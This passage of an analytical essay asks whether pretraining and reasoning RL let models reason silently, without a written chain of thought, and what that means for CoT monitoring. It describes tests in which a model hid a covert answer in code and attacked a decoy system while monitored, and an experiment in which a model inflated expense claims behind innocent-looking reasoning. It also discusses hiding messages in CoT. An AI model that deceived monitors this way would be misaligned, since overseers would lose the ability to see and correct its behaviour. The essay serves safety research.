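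Lambert still lists as open the question of whether RL discovers new capabilities or elicits existing ones. He reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards, and that the share of mathematics and code in a model's earlier training limits what RL can achieve. This complicates the safety argument, because if RL works only on a strong base model, developers have a reason to keep building stronger ones and then apply RL to them.

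### Matching RL by sampling alone

If RL mostly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling might do the same without any training. Karan and Du tested this by sampling from what they call the power distribution. If the base model gives a whole solution $x$ the probability $p(x)$, they aim to draw it with probability

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

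With their preferred value, $\alpha = 4$, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no grader, so it works only to the extent that the solutions a model is more likely to produce also tend to be right.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time, so it can favor an opening that leads only to less likely solutions. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives the first opening more weight, 0.4² = 0.16 against 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. A low temperature instead squares each opening's total probability, which gives the second more weight, 0.6² = 0.36 against 0.16.

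Computing the sum over all possible solutions is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps the old or the new version by a rule that favours the more likely text but sometimes accepts a less likely one. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. The results, in %, next to GRPO training on mathematics problems:

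| Base model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

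On MATH500, power sampling achieves about 86% of RL's gain on both Qwen models, and lowering the temperature achieves more than half. Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but GRPO trained the models only on mathematics. The 60-point win with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, is weak evidence about RL's potential, because that RL run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

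These results count against the premise that inference-only reasoning needs a much stronger base model than RL does, at least for small models and short problems.

Karan and Du's method requires extra computation on every question. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with blocks of $B$ tokens and $N$ rewrites per block, it generates about $NT^2/4B$ tokens, which is $NT/4B$ times the normal amount. For their average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times the normal amount. With the same settings, a 10,000-token answer would take about 130 times the normal amount. Larger blocks would reduce this, but Karan and Du expect them to require more rewrites. RL takes a lot of computation once, during training, and afterwards the model uses the normal amount per token.

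*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) cuts the delay by more than a factor of ten. Its program samples a few continuations from each promising next token, instead of rewriting text, and favours tokens with continuations to which the model assigns high probability. The paper reports matching or beating a GRPO baseline in several settings.

Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of these methods samples from the power distribution. They argue that the methods mostly keep whatever text is most likely, and that a much simpler procedure does nearly as well. It writes 16 solutions in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500, this raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 39.0% to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for a leading power sampler. When they trained the base model to match the power distribution closely, it collapsed into very short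 answers, because short texts have a higher total probability. Sampling therefore improves accuracy even if the theory behind it is wrong. The gains are much smaller for a model that has already had further training. On the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which starts at 73.1%, none of the sampling methods added more than 4 points.

Researchers are still improving these methods. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a conservative sampler and a more exploratory one in parallel and exchanges solutions between them to keep the conservative one from getting stuck. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model that rewards itself can only become more likely to produce solutions it could already sample, so its pass@k limits how much it can improve. A reward based on correct answers, by contrast, adds information from outside the model.

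### Long tasks

Karan and Du tested single responses of at most 3,072 tokens. An agent, which is a model that works through a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results, may write far more. At 100,000 tokens, Karan and Du's method with unchanged settings would generate about 1,300 times the normal amount of text. An agent also can't always rewrite an earlier step, because it may have already sent an email or deleted a file.

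Reliability also matters more on such tasks. If an agent must get 100 steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, a 95% success rate per step gives it less than a 1% chance of finishing. At 99% the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Even sceptics agree that RL makes rare successes frequent, and that could determine whether an agent is useful at all.

Inference-only methods do best where many attempts are practical and a program can check the results, as when software has good tests and the agent works on a copy. A developer can then benefit from the base model's high pass@k. In the olympiad experiment, the base model solved 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the model trained with the best of six RL algorithms solved 28% in one attempt. The same tests would let an RL-trained model try again, though, and it would usually need fewer attempts.

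Developers have mostly chosen RL for long tasks. Lambert describes a rapid shift from mathematics and code to agents, in which DeepSeek V3.2 built reasoning directly into tool use in December 2025 and several open models in 2026 were aimed at long autonomous runs. RL may also add more on long tasks than it does in mathematics. Yue and colleagues studied models that are graded once on a single response, and they suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could give a model experience that its pretraining never contained. A test of this would compare two versions of the same base model, one with a good scaffold and no RL and the other with RL, using the same tools, long tasks and amount of computation.

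## How much can a model do without writing its reasoning down?

The case for training on reasoning assumes that a stronger base model can do more inside the forward pass, since otherwise it would be no harder to oversee. It also assumes that developers who can train a model to reason will have less need to keep making base models stronger. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to both assumptions.

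### Why one forward pass is limited

Suppose a model is given a row of five differently coloured cups and a list of instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth", and must give the final order of the cups. A person would go through the list one swap at a time. A transformer processes all parts of its input at once, so it can merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. A list of 64 swaps takes six rounds of merging, and a list of 128 takes seven. Each round uses up layers, and the number of layers is fixed, so a transformer that works this way will always fail on a long enough list.

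William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). Their theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one pass. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on, and its depth is the number of gates in a row between input and output. Complexity theorists generally believe, though nobody has proved, that such fixed-depth circuits can't solve the five-cup task for lists of every length.

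In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal let the transformer write intermediate tokens before it answers. What it can compute then depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$:

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | No more than threshold circuits of fixed depth |
| About log $n$ | At most slightly more |
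| About $n$ | Any task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup-swapping problem belongs in the third row because the model can write down the current order after each swap, and there are only 120 possible orders. The results in the last two rows assume a small change to how a standard transformer normalises the inputs to its layers.

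In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues kept the precision of a transformer's internal numbers constant, however long the input. This makes a transformer without written steps even weaker, so that it can't determine whether a long string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. With $T$ written steps, it can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates, in effect by writing the output of one gate per token, provided the vectors that represent its tokens grow slightly with the input. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements and squaring a number repeatedly, and the shallow ones did far better with a CoT.

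All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They don't determine how hard a problem a particular model can solve in one pass. A model with a hundred layers could process an enormous list of swaps if it had learned to merge them in pairs, but it would soon run out of layers if it had learned only to follow them in order. Better training can therefore raise no-CoT capability without adding layers.

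### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

Researchers test what a model can do in practice without written reasoning by switching off its reasoning mode or instructing it to give only the answer, and they discard any response that includes reasoning steps. The answer has to be short because each token takes another forward pass and could carry an intermediate result.

A percentage score depends on how hard the chosen problems are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gets round this by comparing success rates with the time that skilled humans need. If a human needs $t$ minutes for a problem, the model's fitted chance of solving it is

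$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as problems get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $P$ is one half when $t = h$.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applied this method to silent reasoning in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025). He gave models fairly easy competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a month earlier, had a no-CoT time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Greenblatt estimated that no-CoT horizons had been doubling about every nine months.

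Greenblatt had no human timings for these problems, so he asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning on, to estimate how long a typical AIME participant would take on each one. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the horizons would be too high by that factor, but the doubling time would still be right. Errors mainly on the hard problems would distort both.

He also found that some models scored better when the prompt repeated the problem several times, and used the better score for those models. Repetition gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and lets it process the second copy with the whole problem already in context. It doesn't remove the limit on serial depth, because the repeated text doesn't carry results from the network's last layers back to its first.

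A time horizon in minutes is also a poor measure of how much computation the model does internally. A problem may take a person half an hour because the trick is hard to spot, while a model that recognises the trick may need only a few more steps. Mathematics scores don't measure how well a model could plan a deception without writing its reasoning down, and no comparable scale exists for that.

### The jump at GPT-6 Astra

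The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the same quantity for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

With both horizons in the formula and an invented slope of $\beta = 1$, Sol would have a 19% chance of answering correctly straight away on a problem that takes a skilled human 15 minutes, and Astra would have a 67% chance.

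The rise is more than eightfold. At Greenblatt's rate, it would have taken about 28 months, but the two models came out within months of each other. Part of the rise may be OpenAI catching up. Extending Greenblatt's trend from Opus 4.5 to Astra's release date gives about 7 minutes, so Sol's 3.6 minutes was low for 2026. Astra's result would still be more than four times the trend's value, though the two tests being compared may have used different problems and timings.

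AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. A test is contaminated when its problems or their solutions appear in the model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Competition problems are especially prone to this because people discuss them online. AISI also had little time for the evaluation.

Randomly generated problems avoid contamination. In an informal test posted on LessWrong, models had to give the final value of a variable after a long series of random arithmetic steps, without using any reasoning tokens. Astra reached a 50% success rate on series about four times as long as Sol could handle. Astra could sometimes predict the result from statistical regularities without doing every step, and with operations chosen to block the obvious shortcuts, the ratio fell to about three. The test measures arithmetic steps rather than minutes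 of competition mathematics, so it can't correct the figure of 30.9 minutes, but it makes it unlikely that contamination explains the whole jump.

Astra still has to write out its reasoning on harder problems. OpenAI gave it software tasks and told it to secretly solve a mathematics problem at the same time, hiding the numerical answer in its code. Astra normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output for these problems. It solved them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. This fits the serial-depth argument that a long enough calculation has to pass through text.

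The argument is weaker when the model is an agent. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of the successful attacks contained no CoT, only tool calls. An agent isn't limited to a single forward pass, because each command it issues and each result it gets back becomes input for the next pass. It can therefore do a long task without writing any reasoning, as long as each step is within its no-CoT capability. The intermediate results then appear in its actions, and a monitor that saw both the actions and the reasoning caught all of these attacks.

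### What pretraining contributes

Developers track the quality of a base model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. They usually report the logarithm:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the $N$ tokens of the test text. A perfect predictor would score 0.

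To predict text well, a model has to do calculations that the text doesn't show. Suppose a document contains "17 × 23 =" followed directly by "391". The writer did the multiplication elsewhere, so the model has to do it in the forward pass to give "391" a high probability. Text is full of conclusions whose working the writer left out, and pretraining trains a model to reach them immediately. Models with lower perplexity should therefore be more capable without CoT.

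OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, RL and training on model-generated data affect monitorability. Because monitorability is hard to measure directly, the study uses two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. It covers OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improved no-CoT reasoning. The study links RL and model-generated data chiefly to controllability.

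The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when nothing stops it, and a monitor can then read it. Still, they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the study, had made a similar point in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says OpenAI can rely less and less on CoT monitoring partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

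*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 2026, adds further evidence. It reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models built from them. draganover calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT time horizon, as OpenAI did in its November study.

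A correlation across successive models is weaker evidence than it appears, because newer models usually have lower perplexity but also more training compute, different training data and more RL. Any of these could contribute to what they can do silently. A cleaner test would compare base models that differ in perplexity but share the same architecture and later training. Still, the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, since pretraining directly rewards silent computation and two collections of evidence agree.

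This supports one part of the case for training on reasoning. A developer who reaches a given level of performance with a better base model probably ends up with a stronger forward pass. How much RL itself adds to the forward pass has to be measured separately.

### Recurrent depth

A developer can also add silent computation through recurrent depth, in which a looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once. If a model has 20 layers and runs the middle 10 three times, each token goes through 5 + 30 + 5 = 40 layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only 20.

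Looping weakens the limits described above, because the number of loops can grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a looped transformer can solve tasks like the five cups at any length if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This matches the pairwise merging of swaps, where doubling the list adds only one round.

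The technology publication The Information first reported that Astra uses this method. Fortune (2026) followed in September, reporting that the method is attractive because it can reduce the computing power each prompt requires. Safety researchers worry because some of the model's reasoning then takes place without words.

Pachocki responded that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The computation graph is the network of operations that turns input into output, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. If he is right, Astra has not moved to unlimited hidden reasoning.

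Doubling a model's depth can still matter. A model that follows the swaps one by one could handle twice as many, while one that merges them in pairs could go from six rounds to twelve, raising its limit from 64 swaps to 4,096. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. In the informal arithmetic test, Astra handled series about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, a larger gain than twice the depth would give if each step took the same number of layers. Better pretraining could account for the difference, since a model can learn to use the same layers more efficiently.

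It also matters whether "depth" refers to one token or to a whole response. When a transformer processes a new token, it reads stored results from earlier tokens. In an ordinary transformer, this never passes information from the top layers back to the bottom ones, but in some looped designs it can. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn, a research model that can save memory by letting different loops share storage. An early loop on the new token may then read what a late loop stored for the previous token.

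Suppose such a model runs ten loops per token and writes 1,000 tokens. The depth per token is ten loops, but a hidden chain of reasoning could in principle run through thousands of loops. Writing the tokens would give the model time to compute, even if they were only filler. No public evidence shows that Astra works this way, and Pachocki's statement would rule it out if he was counting depth over the whole response.

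A common definition would settle such questions, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one, building on a concept from Google DeepMind. Its measure is a proxy for how much serial thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

It is still unclear how much of Astra's jump comes from looping. When OpenAI released the model, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not architectural changes. The November study, which he co-authored, lists some architectural changes among the things that improve no-CoT reasoning. Both can be true if the changes in Astra were small. Outsiders could separate the two influences only if OpenAI published results for otherwise similar models with and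 without looping.

### Did reasoning RL replace stronger base models?

The commenter who made the case for training on reasoning hoped that it would reduce the incentive to build stronger base models. Data that bear on this hope came out in late 2026, when OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki explains the figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Microsoft then reported a score for one of its own base models on the same text, using the same division of text into tokens. The last column converts each score into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms:

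| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences multiply with each token, so over a 100-token passage the model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

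The blogger thezvi went through the chart point by point and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the chart then falls steeply through 2026.

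The commenter's prediction roughly held for the first period. According to Pachocki, the results that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4's release. The company then made its models far more capable while the measured quality of its base models barely changed. On these figures, RL took the place of a stronger forward pass for a time.

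That period ended in 2026, when OpenAI was improving its base models and training them to reason at the same time. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only slightly to automation. If so, some of that work was probably under way while the curve was still flat. OpenAI was still pursuing stronger base models during those years.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who also writes about trends in AI, is concerned that the graph's shape, including the flat stretch, is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

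He also points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with longer tokens produces fewer of them from the same text, so each one is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code (an invented figure), a later model that scored 0.91 would be as good as one that scored about 0.86 with the old tokenizer, and the chart would not show the improvement. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens would solve this. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that developers may need to report scores in that form.

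If the flat stretch is an artefact of this sort, base models were improving all along and RL never displaced them. An error in the other direction would exaggerate the recent fall, which could happen if newer training data resembled OpenAI's code more closely. But OpenAI's account of its research and Astra's results without a CoT both point to a real improvement in 2026. So on the most likely readings of the chart, the hope that RL would keep developers from building stronger base models fails for 2026, at least at OpenAI.

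Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways of drawing them out. On that view, RL makes a better base model more valuable. According to Inc. Russia, earlier research at OpenAI found that a relatively small model with a long CoT can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run. The cost per token is roughly proportional to the size of the model, so a model half as large that writes four times as much costs about twice as much per answer. A company that serves millions of users therefore has a strong financial reason to choose the larger model with the shorter CoT.

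Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to CoT monitoring. A perplexity limit would directly restrict one source of silent reasoning. It would be less effective against looped layers, which can let a model reason for longer before each token even when its perplexity hardly changes.

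## Does reinforcement learning move reasoning into the forward pass or out of it?

Better pretraining strengthens the reasoning a model can do within a forward pass. RL on reasoning might strengthen it further or have no effect. The commenter who argued for training on reasoning also claimed that RL "done right" discourages strong reasoning in the forward pass. Outcome reward has no term that penalises reasoning the model doesn't write out, so any such effect has to be indirect.

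### Why outcome reward can favour written steps

Suppose that on some type of problem a model writes out the steps that decide the answer with probability $q$, and otherwise gets to the answer without them. It is right with probability $V_w$ when it writes the steps and $V_s$ when it works silently. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected reward is

$$J = q\,V_w + (1-q)\,V_s$$

Training can change how often the model writes the steps, and it can also make the model better at working silently. Let $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. Then

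$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = q(1-q)(V_w - V_s), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial V_s} = 1-q$$

The pressure to write steps therefore depends on how much they help, and better silent skill raises reward only on the attempts where the model works silently. On a long calculation where $V_w$ is 0.9 and $V_s$ is 0.1, the model soon writes its steps nearly every time. Once it does so 99% of the time, a gain in silent skill raises average reward by a hundredth as much as it would if the model never wrote steps.

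This supports a weaker claim than the commenter's. Training makes silent reasoning rarer on such problems and removes most of the incentive to improve it, but nothing in the formula lowers $V_s$. A model that could work something out silently before RL can probably still do so after it.

The formula also treats the two skills as separate, although the model uses the same weights for both. Brandes's objection applies here because RL also improves the forward passes that write the CoT. Some of that improvement could carry over to answers given without a CoT, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

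### The loan officer

A model can also learn to reason in the forward pass while still writing a CoT. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post, explains this with a training environment that Andy Arditi and colleagues used. The model plays a loan officer who reads an application, writes an analysis and recommends approval or rejection. The reward follows a simple rule that the model isn't told, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans.

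Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after writing a paragraph about their income. The reward reinforces that paragraph, although it had nothing to do with the rule. The reward also strengthens any link inside the network between "Canadian" in the application and "approve" in the recommendation. This link works without the CoT, because the forward pass that produces the recommendation also reads the application.

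A CoT that gives nationality as the reason also gets reinforced, but only while it leads to the right answer more often than the silent link does. Once the link is reliable, both earn the same reward, so training favors neither. The model may go on writing about income indefinitely. The post calls such text vestigial, like organs that evolution has left in place after they lost their use.

On this account, written and silent reasoning compete during training, and the outcome depends partly on what the base model tends to write. Arditi and colleagues tested one rule that approved applicants with positive net income and another that approved those with negative net income. A base model that mentions income will usually favor applicants who have more of it, which improves accuracy under the first rule but reduces it under the second. RL tended to make the model mention an attribute more often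 if mentioning it was associated with correct answers before training, and less often if it was associated with wrong ones.

This affects arithmetic less than loan decisions. A reward strengthens an answer token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. After a CoT that ends "so the total is 77", the model is almost certain to answer 77, so rewarding that answer changes little. After a paragraph about an applicant's income, the model may give "approve" a probability of only 60%. The reward then strengthens whatever else in the network made "approve" more likely.

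To test whether the trained model still needed its CoT, Arditi forced it to start its response with the recommendation. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its analysis first. Without the analysis, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% if the prompt asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the model can do most of the reasoning internally, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

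That reading is plausible but generous. When the model had to answer immediately, its error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%, and the post gives no score for the model before RL. If half of the applications deserved approval, random guessing would score 50%, and the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. The CoT may have supplied some of the lost advantage. As the post points out, a model could learn to write an indirect sign of the applicant's nationality in its CoT and then use it when it answers.

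The rule is also very simple. A commenter on the post ran into the same limit with a model that filed expense claims. The reward favoured larger payouts and penalised any open plan to lie, and the model learned to inflate the amounts while writing innocent-looking CoTs. It kept inflating them when the commenter deleted the CoT. But the commenter could not produce a case in which the behaviour needed planning and still got past the monitor. So far, these experiments show only simple habits moving into the forward pass.

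### Length penalties

Plain outcome reward doesn't care whether the model writes a useless step or leaves it out. A length penalty does. If the written steps take $L$ tokens and each token costs $\lambda$, the pressure to write them becomes

$$q(1-q)(V_w - V_s - \lambda L)$$

Here are three invented cases in which writing the steps costs 0.1:

| Type of problem | $V_w$ | $V_s$ | Net benefit of writing, no penalty | Net benefit of writing, with penalty |
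|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculation | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| Calculation the model can nearly do silently | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rule the model has fully absorbed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.10 |

The penalty has little effect on the long calculation. For the calculation that the model can nearly do silently, the penalty reverses the pressure, so training now favours skipping the steps even though the model makes more mistakes without them. As the model skips them more often, training also rewards silent skill more, so $V_s$ should rise. The model may then be able to do problems silently that were slightly too hard before. Serial depth limits this process, but plain outcome reward exerts no comparable pressure towards that limit.

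A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* guessed that outcome RL with a strong length penalty would mostly remove vestigial text on familiar inputs. The post replies that the loan model would then probably write no CoT at all. The unstated habit would remain, and an overseer would lose even the unreliable hints in the old text.

People who worry about hidden messages in the chain of thought disagree about its length for another reason. Some want models to ramble, because a model that has practised choosing its words carefully could use that skill to avoid suspicion. Others point out that a longer text has more room for a hidden message.

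Developers have already built training that rewards models for skipping chain-of-thought. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that long thinking brought notable benefits only on challenging problems, and introduced an RL algorithm that teaches a model to decide whether to think based on a problem's difficulty. Inc. Russia's report on OpenAI's study of monitorability across the model lifecycle lists the desire to save computing power among the causes of less transparent reasoning.

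Some evidence suggests that shortening a CoT makes it harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used CoT compression as one way to produce models with poorly monitorable CoTs for their experiments. This doesn't establish that the missing steps moved into the forward pass, because compression might remove text that was useful to a monitor but that the model never needed.

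### Teaching a model to do without its steps

The clearest evidence that written reasoning can move into the forward pass comes from training designed to move it there. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write out its working, then gradually removed the working. For 12 × 34, the full working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408 (they wrote the digits in reverse order, which makes the steps easier to predict). The next stage of training leaves out the first token of the working, the stage after that leaves out the first two, and so on until the model must answer directly from the question.

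If the working is $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and the first $s$ tokens are gone, the model learns by minimising

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

At every stage, then, the model learns to predict what is left of the working as well as the answer. Accuracy in %:

| Task | Model | Trained on answers only | Working removed gradually | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit × 4-digit | GPT-2 Small | 29 | 100 | 100 |
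| 5-digit × 5-digit | GPT-2 Small | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 9-digit × 9-digit | GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| GSM8K word problems | GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GSM8K word problems | Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| GSM8K word problems | Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that was then five years old, learned to do nine-digit multiplication without writing out any of the working, which is typically 246 tokens long.

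This result weakens the commenter's modular-arithmetic example, which relies on GPT small's failure to learn direct answers. GPT-2 Small likewise failed at nine-digit multiplication when trained on answers alone, scoring zero, but it learned to do the task silently with nearly perfect accuracy when training began with the written steps. So when a model fails to learn a task from answers alone, an overseer can't conclude that it will never do the task silently after learning to write the steps.

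But the method took much deliberate work. Deng and colleagues used 808,000 training problems for each size of multiplication. On seven-digit numbers they removed 8 tokens per pass through the data. Removing 16 gave worse results, as did removing tokens from the end of the written steps first. They also had to reset part of the training algorithm whenever they removed a token. The method worked much less well on word problems, whose steps vary more, and Phi-3 gained only 3 points there over training on answers alone. *SIM-CoT* (2025), which replaces written steps with internal ones, supervises each internal step separately because this makes training more stable.

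In 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta had a model answer questions with slow methods, such as rephrasing the question first, and then trained it to give the resulting answers directly. The trained model kept much of the benefit of several methods, but not of chain of thought on mathematics problems.

In all of this work, researchers removed the steps from the training data and trained the model on what remained. Ordinary outcome RL doesn't remove any steps. The closest equivalent in RL is a length penalty, which rewards each shorter solution as soon as the model can produce it. Even then, the model first has to find a shorter solution that works, whereas Deng and colleagues supplied the right answer at every stage.

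### Reasoning models with the thinking switched off

Another approach is to take a finished reasoning model and stop it from thinking. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. Such models search for a solution at length in a marked-off block, then write a shorter solution for the user. The researchers filled in the block with a statement that the thinking was finished, then let the model continue.

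On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did as well without its thinking block as with it, and used less than a third of the tokens. On mathematics and programming, it usually did worse without the block when it had one attempt, but caught up when it had many attempts. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, it scored 51.3% without the block and 28.9% with it when limited to 700 tokens.

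The model still wrote a step-by-step solution after the empty block, and for this question that solution counts as a CoT. The result therefore doesn't show that the reasoning had moved into the forward pass. At 700 tokens, it compares a short CoT with a long one that a program cut off before forcing the model to give a final answer.

Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture. Even with an empty thinking block, the reasoning model scored far higher than the chat model on AIME and LiveCodeBench, so training on long reasoning had evidently improved its short solutions too. Stronger forward passes or better habits in setting out a solution could explain this. Neither would be an effect of RL on the reasoning model itself, because its developers made it by training a Qwen model to imitate text from DeepSeek-R1.

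### Scores before and after RL

None of these experiments compares one base model's no-CoT score before and after ordinary outcome RL. The loan experiment comes closest, but has only the score after training.

OpenAI's lifecycle study provides the most direct evidence on this question. Its summary links RL and model-generated data to controllability but doesn't list either as a cause of better silent reasoning. The summary would probably have mentioned RL if it were a large cause, but it could have left out a small contribution.

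The correlation draganover found between perplexity and no-CoT capability is consistent with this account, but it would be just as strong if RL gave every model about the same boost.

The informal arithmetic test gives a rough upper limit on how much reasoning RL improved what models can do silently. Astra's lead on this test was about sevenfold over GPT-4 and fourfold over Sol, which puts Sol at about 1.75 times GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and Sol, OpenAI introduced reasoning RL, scaled it up enormously, and somewhat improved its base models. Together, these changes less than doubled silent performance on this test. The fourfold gain came between Sol and Astra, when base models were improving fast.

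This is only one informal arithmetic test, and if Sol has fewer layers than GPT-4, that could have hidden part of a gain from RL. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning RL is the main source of strong silent reasoning.

RL may also affect later models through training data. Developers can include text from reasoning models in the data for the next base model, and the effect should depend on whether that text includes the reasoning. If it does, the next model learns to predict each step from the previous ones. If it includes only the question and the answer, the model has to learn to produce the answer in one pass, much as in the last stage of Deng and colleagues' training. Reasoning models often keep their CoT separate from the answer that users see, so the answers people copy onto the web may lack the reasoning. RL on one model could therefore strengthen the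 forward pass of its successor, and testing the first model before and after RL would not detect this.

### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could take one base model, train copies of it in different ways, and test each copy at intervals on problems that it must answer immediately:

| Training given to the copy | What its no-CoT score would reveal |
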